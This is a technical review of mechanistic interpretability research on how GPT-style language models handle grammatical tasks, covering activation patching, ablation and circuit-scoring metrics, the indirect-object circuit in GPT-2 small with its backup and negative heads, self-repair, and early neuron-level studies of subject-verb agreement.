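# Circuits for grammatical behaviour in GPT-style language models

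## Circuits, interventions and the three grammatical tasks

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Grammar suits this work because a grammatical task has a clear right answer, which often depends on a single word. Most of the studies use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or Pythia, a series of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. Some use Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Anyone can download the weights of these models. Experimenters need them because they have to read and overwrite numbers inside the network while it runs.

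A claimed circuit may leave out parts that the model uses, be unable to perform the task without the rest of the network, or work only on the kind of sentence used to find it. Much of the argument in this literature is about how to detect these failures.

### Inside a decoder-only transformer

GPT-style models are decoder-only transformers. They process text from left to right and predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing, and its content at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have written. Information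 stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and the heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each head does two separable things. One matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends: it compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each earlier position (and with itself), and the resulting scores become weights that sum to one. Another matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies from those positions. If x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

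h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributes. GPT-2 small, the model with the best-known circuit, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The label "9.6", or "L9H6", means layer 9, head 6.

The other part of a layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each hidden unit, or MLP neuron, computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back into the stream. "Neuron" below means the value after the nonlinearity and before the output projection.

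After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalising the logits gives probabilities. Most experiments track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of the competing wrong token. The normalising constant cancels in a difference, so the difference in log probability that some papers report is the same quantity.

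If an early word governs the choice of a later one, some attention head has to carry the relevant information across, and that information must be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer until the model makes its prediction. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods on linguistic tasks, bases its search for features on this bottleneck. If a feature of the input affects the output, an experimenter should be able to find it in at least one position at each layer.

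### Three tasks

Linguists test grammatical knowledge with minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In a circuit study, both inputs are normally grammatical, and each requires a different next word.

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the right answer is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, along with a 26-head circuit for it in GPT-2 small. They note that a simple recipe suffices: collect the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. This recipe works without identifying subjects or objects because the name that occurs once in their sentences is always the indirect object. IOI is therefore the least grammatical of the three tasks, and arguably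 the easiest to analyse.

Subject-verb agreement is closer to what a linguist would call syntax. "The key to the cabinet" calls for "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is the same in both. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that any mechanism for agreement must recognise and store the number of the subject, transport it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and license the matching verb form there. They count a pair of sentences as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both, since a model that always preferred "is" would otherwise get half the sentences right.

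The third task concerns filler-gap dependencies. In "The bagel, I liked", the object of "liked" (the filler) comes at the front of the sentence, leaving an empty place (the gap) after the verb, where an object would normally go. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which a full stop can follow, and "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object such as "him". A mechanism for this has to register at "who" that a filler still needs a gap, keep that information available up to the verb, and there lower the probability of an object.

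This task resembles agreement, except that a filler may be a clause or more away from its gap ("I know who Mary said the man liked"), whereas a subject and its verb are always in the same clause. Boguraev and colleagues therefore use agreement as a control, hypothesising that it should not rely on the filler-gap mechanism. A preference for the full stop shows that the model predicts a gap after "liked", but not that it treats "who" as the person liked.

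### Reading information and changing it

Probing is an older way to study grammar inside a network. The researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's activations. If a probe at "cabinet" can predict whether the subject was "key" or "keys", the activations there contain that information, but the model may not use it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained syntax probes on 32 open-weight models and found that how well the probes recovered sentence structure did not predict the models' accuracy on minimal pairs, including agreement and filler-gap pairs.

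Researchers have therefore turned to intervention. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn filler-gap dependencies, gives the usual rationale, which is to manipulate a model's internal representations and look for the aspects that are causally responsible for a behaviour. The logic comes from causal inference. If a researcher replaces one activation and the model then behaves as though it had received a different sentence, that activation contributed to the behaviour.

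### Patching and ablation on one sentence pair

Take "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the plural sentence and stores its activations. Then comes a run on the singular sentence, in which the stored plural value overwrites one chosen activation, and the rest of the network computes onward from there. Let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the effect of an activation a is

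IE(a) = m(singular sentence | do(a = a_plural)) − m(singular sentence)

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set by hand. A large positive effect means that a carries number and that the verb depends on it. The chosen activation can be the output of a whole head, a single neuron, a direction that the experimenter has learned from data (distributed alignment search, or DAS), or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

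The result of patching is certain in advance at two places. If "key" and "keys" are each one token, the inputs differ only at that position, so overwriting the residual stream there before the first layer turns the whole run into the plural run. Overwriting the stream at "cabinet" after the last layer produces the plural run's prediction, because the prediction depends on that vector alone. Somewhere in the middle layers, the effect of patching "key" fades and the effect of patching "cabinet" grows, and the heads in those layers are the candidates for the transport step.

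Patching finds only what differs between the two inputs. A head that signals "a verb comes next" does so for both "key" and "keys", so patching its output from one input into the other changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the IOI task. Replacing one name with a new one throughout the sentence locates where the model represents the values of the names. Changing which name is repeated, while keeping the first clause the same, locates information about which name is the indirect object. The two experiments can pick out different components even though they use the same model and task.

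Ordinary patching also cannot show which route an effect takes through the model. Suppose that patching head A at "cabinet" shifts the verb. A might raise the logit of "are" directly, or it might feed a later head B that does so. Every component after A receives the altered value, so the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do so. The first two runs record the activations for the singular and plural sentences. A third run, on the singular sentence, gives A its plural value and holds every other head at its singular value while the MLPs recompute. The experimenter records the input B would have received. The fourth run repeats the singular sentence and replaces only B's input with the recorded value. Any resulting change in the verb comes from the route from A to B. To test A's direct effect on the verb, the experimenter follows the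 same procedure with the final state of the residual stream as the receiver instead of B. An effect counts as direct even if it passes through MLPs, but not if it passes through another head.

Patching flips the subject's number, while ablation is meant to remove it. The crude version sets an activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set.

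Suppose the reference set contains many sentences built like the key-and-cabinet pair, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. The average output of a number-carrying head then lies between its singular and plural values, so it doesn't indicate which kind of subject a sentence has. Averaging preserves anything the head writes for every sentence in the set. Therefore, if a circuit keeps working when everything outside it is set to its mean, the experiment has shown how the model distinguishes singular from plural once it is due to produce a verb, but not how the model determines that a verb should come next.

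The choice of reference set therefore affects what the ablation removes. If the set contained only singular subjects, the average would still encode "singular", and the ablation would leave in place the information it was meant to delete. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in the IOI task, where every sentence repeats a name. An average over those sentences would have preserved the fact that some name recurs, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders later opened a dispute over how much such choices change a circuit's score.

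### Scoring a circuit

Write M for the full model and C for the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference, correct minus wrong, when the experimenter mean-ablates everything outside C. F(M) is the same average for the intact model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a difference, which should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Marks and colleagues use a normalised ratio, which should be close to 1:

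(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, a model with every node at its mean. F(∅) is the score the model gets with information about the kind of sentence but not the particular one. The two measures can give different impressions of the same circuit. Suppose the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1. The difference between the model and the circuit is 1, and a report might say that the circuit recovers 75% of the logit difference, while the normalised ratio is 67%. The ratio can also exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components working against the right answer can score higher than the full model.

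A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues show with a toy example. A model has two identical, separate circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer. In the agreement task, these would be two independent routes from "keys" to the verb. A researcher who finds only C1 has a perfectly faithful circuit, because C1 alone does everything the model does, but has missed half of the mechanism.

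Two criteria try to catch this, and unhelpfully both go by the name of completeness. Wang and colleagues require that circuit and model stay alike whatever one removes from both. For every subset K of the circuit, this quantity should be small (the backslash means "without"):

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

In the toy case, let K be all of C1. The circuit without C1 is empty and fails, while the model without C1 still has C2 and succeeds. The gap is as large as it can be, so C1 fails the test. The test is hard to run in full because a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, about 67 million. Researchers can only sample them and may miss a subset with a large gap.

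Marks and colleagues ask something simpler. They remove the circuit and compute the normalised ratio for what remains, the complement:

(F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The ideal is now 0, since none of the behaviour should survive. C1 fails this test as well, because C2 remains and keeps the ratio at 1. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a version of the complement test, arguing that the other test is unreliable when too few subsets are sampled. Yao and colleagues use a conceptually similar "necessity" score, for which they mean-ablate a component and measure how much of the preference for the right verb disappears. Instead of faithfulness they report "sufficiency", for which they swap a component's activations between the two sentences of a pair and measure how far the verb prediction follows the swap.

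The complement test takes less computation because it checks only one of the subsets covered by the other criterion. Setting K = C in the subset formula gives the gap between F(∅) and F(M \ C), which is the numerator of the complement ratio. A circuit can therefore pass the complement test and still be incomplete. Suppose the researcher finds C1 plus a single indispensable node of C2. Removing these from the model disables both routes, so the complement scores 0 even though the circuit contains almost nothing of C2.

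The stray node in that example is what minimality should weed out. Wang and colleagues require that for every node v in the circuit there be some set K of other circuit nodes for which the following is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The set K is there because of redundancy. In the circuit that contains both C1 and C2, removing one node of C1 changes nothing as long as C2 covers for it. With C2 already gone, the same node becomes indispensable. The stray node never does, whatever else goes. If a working route scores 1 and a broken one 0, the toy case comes out like this:

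| Circuit found | Faithfulness ratio (ideal 1) | Complement test (ideal 0) | Largest subset gap (ideal 0) | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| C1 and one node of C2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| C1 and C2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Only the subset gap and the minimality test tell the last two rows apart.

This kind of redundancy also occurs in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda point to backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a job, and they compare the arrangement to an OR gate. The usual way to search for circuits is to corrupt one part at a time and check whether the behaviour suffers. Chen and colleagues argue that most discovery methods take this corrupting approach. It misses redundant parts, because when one is corrupted the other still produces the behaviour. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one part at a time does find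 them, since either is enough to bring the behaviour back, but this misses parts that work only in combination. The preference for small circuits makes the problem worse, because dropping one of two redundant routes makes the circuit smaller without reducing its faithfulness.

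## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, traced by hand

When Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification, they believed it was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They traced the circuit by hand, first finding the attention heads that directly affect the prediction, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names in the sentence. Other researchers have since returned to the circuit to check its parts or try out new methods.

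### The sentences

The data come from 15 templates for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each template has two versions, which differ in the order of the names in the first clause. In two of the templates, one person says something to the other instead of giving them an object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short list of common words. All of these words are one token long, so that positions line up across sentences. Below, IO is the position of "Mary", S1 and S2 are the first and second "John" (S for subject), and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

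GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the indirect object exceeds that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and it is the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. But the average probability of the indirect object is only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject, so most of the remaining probability must go to other words, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

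Wang and colleagues used their three-name sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", for both patching and ablation. For ablation, they averaged each head's output separately for each template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another.

### From the prediction back to the names

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

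| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

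Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the prediction by path-patching the direct route from each head at END to the output. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These three heads attend from END mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

Two tests support this. In the first, across 500 sentences, the more one of these heads attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The second test simulated a head attending only to one name. The experimenters took the residual stream at that name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for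 an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

A name mover produces "Mary" because it attends to "Mary", so the next step was to explain why it attends there. A head's attention depends on a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at each earlier one. "Mary" occurs early in the sentence, before anything shows which name will recur, so its key probably contains little about the task. This leaves the query at END as the likely explanation. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so they are called S-inhibition heads.

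The S-inhibition heads themselves attend from END to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could pass on two things. A token signal would contain the name "John" and reduce attention to that name wherever it occurs. A position signal would contain the location of S1 and reduce attention to that place, whatever name stands there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by running altered sentences and patching the S-inhibition outputs from them into the original run:

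- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

Combining these changes gives every pairing of signals. The logit differences after patching, with "Mary" still counted as the right answer, were as follows:

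| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let P be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let T be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The table then fits

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. (All six measured values are a little higher than the formula predicts, so a constant term would have improved the fit.) Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Inverting both signals makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. The position in question seems to be relative. When the experimenters patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts both occurrences of "John" by the same amount, the logit difference stayed at 3.57.

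S-inhibition heads carry the location of S1 without attending to it, so some earlier head must have brought that information to S2. Patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the pattern of an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had described earlier. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. This relies on an earlier previous-token head, which writes at B that the preceding token was A. Patching the routes into the induction heads' keys at "went" revealed two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

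The best evidence for these labels comes from a separate test that involved no names or sentences. Researchers fed GPT-2 small 100 random tokens, then the same 100 again. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to an earlier copy of the current token. The induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, were among the top five for attention to the token after that earlier copy, and among the 20 heads that did most to raise the correct next token's score.

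The ordinary behaviour of induction heads doesn't explain their role in the IOI circuit. An ordinary induction head would help predict "went" after the second "John" (S2), but the circuit needs a pointer to the first (S1). Wang and colleagues tested for this pointer by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Altering the position information in the heads' outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Altering only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So the position signal originates in these heads, and the token signal must have another source, presumably the residual stream at S2, which already contains "John". Wang and colleagues didn't establish how an induction head encodes a position, and they didn't have time to check the weights of either type of head.

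The last three heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and so how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. These three heads have more diffuse attention, and the paper calls them "fuzzy". Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random tokens. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier occurrence.

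### Heads that lower the right answer

Using path patching, Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" like the name movers but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of W_OV reversed, their copy score is 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

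McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function, which they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. At "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already occurs in the sentence, so 10.7 suppresses it too, even though it is the right answer. When the researchers replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from three-name sentences, both negative heads attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

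The weights of 10.7 support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution remained. The figure falls to 45% when measured by absolute change in the training loss. A stricter test, which computed the head's attention only from what the model was predicting, preserved 25%, or 61% after some tuning. Copy suppression is clearly 10.7's main function, but this account still doesn't explain much of how the head selects its targets.

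The guess about hedging also has some support. Removing head 10.7's direct effect shifts GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues regard hedging as only one of three possible reasons why such heads develop. The heads might instead correct earlier heads that copy too readily. Or they might stop the current token from predicting itself, a risk in models like GPT-2 that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. That last theory can't fully explain these heads, because a weaker form of copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use two separate matrices.

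### Removing the name movers

Several classes contain near-duplicate heads, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the output, and the negative heads' effects became less negative, with that of head 10.7 turning slightly positive. The researchers labelled the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% "backup name movers".

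The backup name movers are a mixed group. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favours "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and seems to track the subjects of clauses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the circuit to test a theory of how models respond to ablation, points out that 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer work in parallel, and the third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer, so removing the name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. These two heads can matter more once the name movers are gone, but they can't be compensating for the loss in the way the word "backup" implies.

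Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of it in the IOI task to the two negative heads. With the name movers gone, there is no prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering its logit. In the true backup heads, the name movers' output normally reduces attention to names that the name movers have already copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Removing the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the output made little difference to most backup heads, so they mostly respond to something else in it, though it is unclear what.

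The newest measurements come from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the eight at their original outputs after the removal cost another 0.57. They also searched for backup heads systematically, scoring each head u by how much more it matters once the name movers S are gone:

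score(u) = E(ablating u when S is already ablated) − E(ablating u alone)

Here E is the size of the resulting change in the model's output distribution. An irrelevant head scores about 0, and so does one that matters equally in both conditions. The score largely recovered the documented list. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looks only at the intact model. But the eight heads with the highest scores account for more of the repair than the original eight do, and holding them at their original outputs reduced performance by 0.90. The 2022 list of backup heads seems to be a decent first draft, which is roughly how "Interpretability in the Wild" presented it, acknowledging that the selection was somewhat arbitrary.

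Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so may favour networks with spare components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. When they ablated a whole attention layer during factual recall, later layers made up for some of the loss, up to about 70% in the middle of the network. They concluded that this disproved the dropout hypothesis.

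Dropout fails as a general explanation of self-repair. It may still have contributed to the backup heads of GPT-2 small, since McGrath and colleagues studied a different model on a different task. They didn't establish another cause, but they conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks parts of a network during training, which would reward robustness in the same way as dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, offer a more deflationary account. They ablated single heads in several model families, including Pythia, on general text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied wildly from one token to the next. Part of it involves no other head at all. A transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. If S is that size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, removing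 a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel changes a logit by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the loss of the head's own direct contribution. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, that the head contributed 0.5, and that S/S′ is 1.02. The head's removal costs 0.51, but everything that remains grows by 2%, which returns 0.30. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no component has done anything to compensate. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they warn against treating the number as precise. Another part comes from small, changing sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when it is missing.

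Rescaling should matter less in the IOI task, where a 2% increase in a logit difference of about 3.5 is only 0.07. Gong and colleagues found this too. When they held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so these heads do change their behaviour.

The backup name movers may not be dedicated spares. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with every other head intact. They also move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This fits a picture in which several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it, and its output removes the signal that would trigger the rest. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

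Self-repair can hide important heads from a search that uses ablation, but Rushing and Nanda think this problem is limited. The search only has to determine whether a head belongs in the circuit, and important heads usually have so much more effect than the others that they stand out even when self-repair greatly reduces that effect. In this case, however, a search that ablated all the name movers together would have found almost nothing.

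### How well the circuit scored

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Later researchers obtained quite different figures by changing details of the ablation. To test minimality, Wang and colleagues showed that removing each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's score, for some choice of other heads to remove first. This threshold is low enough that heads 9.0 and 11.9 meet it with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion also uses absolute values, so a head can meet it even if removing it raises the circuit's score. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing the name mover 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

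The circuit's weak point was completeness. The circuit and the full model still behaved alike when the experimenters removed random subsets of heads or whole classes, such as all the name movers, from both. The experimenters then built subsets greedily, drawing a handful of heads at each step and adding the one whose removal had the largest effect. Removing these subsets produced gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One subset consisted of heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, a mixture of three classes with no obvious explanation. The gaps show that the circuit is missing components the model uses when such heads are removed.

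A naive circuit of 13 heads, half the size of the full circuit, served as a baseline. It had no backup, negative or fuzzy heads, yet it came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads in both the circuit and the model showed that the naive circuit was much less complete, which is the reason to include the other 13 heads. When a greedy search chose which heads to knock out, the two circuits did equally badly. The extra heads therefore make the explanation hold up under the interventions a researcher would naturally try, but not under the worst ones found so far.

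Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the resulting drops in logit difference. The drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding their own eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, which is still about half the original discrepancy, even though this failure is now well known.

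The size of the circuit also depends on how one counts. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A sentence of about 16 tokens has about 2,300 such pairs, and the circuit uses each of its 26 heads at only one position. Those 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The 1.1% figure is fair for the computation on one sentence, but it understates how much of GPT-2 small is involved.

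Those 26 heads also depend on parts that nobody explained. The experimenters left every MLP in place throughout. Ablating the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the names. Ablating any other single MLP has little effect, but ablating all of them after the first drives the logit difference to −1.1, so the later MLPs are necessary as a group. The circuit includes them, but their function is unexplained. The paper also does not establish why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", although the whole mechanism depends on it. No earlier head had a significant direct effect on their queries.

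### Repeating the other name

If the model relies on repetition, repeating the indirect object as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

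This prediction follows from the circuit and was correct, though they concede that somebody could have made it without the circuit. The three-step recipe that the circuit is supposed to implement would delete both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still chose correctly in more than three quarters of cases, so some other mechanism must be involved. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis does not cover, and later work on altered sentences found further behaviour that the recipe does not predict.

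### Whether the task needs grammar

Researchers disagree about what kind of task this is, mostly without noticing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls it "linguistically fundamental". *Beyond Components* (2025), which analyses circuits at a finer scale than whole heads, presents it as a test of resolving coreference between names in complex syntax, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes it as syntactic name binding. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), however, reduces the task to six-token strings with no verb or preposition. The model receives "John Mary Mary" between two marker tokens and must answer "John".

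Two different rules could explain this. *MIB* and *Beyond Components* both say that the model should choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which requires some analysis of the sentence. The other rule is to delete the repeated name, which requires no such analysis. The two rules give the same answer in all 15 templates, so we can't tell from the 99.3% which one GPT-2 small uses. The six-token version shows that a transformer can learn the second rule without any language, but GPT-2 small learned from real text and might do something else.

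The evidence suggests that the position signal, the larger of the two, reflects repetition rather than grammatical role, because it comes from duplicate-token and induction heads, whose characteristic attention patterns also appear on random tokens. The token signal is harder to interpret. It contains the name at S2, and the S-inhibition heads might attend there because "John" is a repeated name or because "John" is the subject of "gave". The fuzzy heads, which strengthen that attention, seem to respond to repetition. The sentences with two repeated names can't separate the two explanations, because "Mary" is both a repeated name and a subject in every inserted sentence.

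The 23.4% error rate on those sentences fits neither rule. A model that chose whichever name was not the last subject would have been unaffected by "Mary was tired", while a model that could only delete repeated names would have had to guess and been wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small may combine repetition with some information about subjects, possibly from head 9.7. It could also just give more weight to the most recent repetition, which in these sentences is always "John".

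Part of the task is certainly grammatical, since the model has to detect that "gave a drink to" needs a recipient. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit does not explain this part.

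## Agreement located in attention heads and neurons

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to register the subject's number, carry it to the position where it predicts the verb, and use it there. It can't do this by spotting a repeated word. To find the components responsible, several groups have overwritten or removed neurons, heads and parts of layers, while Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features instead. The findings fit together well for the Gemma and Pythia model families but are harder to reconcile for GPT-2.

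### Swapping single neurons

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Here the treatment is a change in the subject's number and the intermediate variable is a neuron. In practice this is activation patching with the results expressed as ratios. For a given sentence, let

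y = p(wrong verb) / p(right verb)

Changing "key" to "keys" while keeping the same two verbs makes this ratio large, because the verb that was wrong is now right. The total effect is the relative change:

TE = y(after the change) / y(before) − 1 = 1 / (y_sg · y_pl) − 1

Here y_sg and y_pl are the ratios for the singular and plural sentences, each calculated with the verb that is correct for that sentence. If the correct verb is 50 times as probable as the incorrect one after the singular subject and 40 times as probable after the plural one, the total effect is 50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999.

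The researchers used six kinds of sentence, with 300 prompts for each. In two, the verb comes straight after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses" and "The friend that the lawyers like". In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them. The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, from the 6-layer DistilGPT-2 to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

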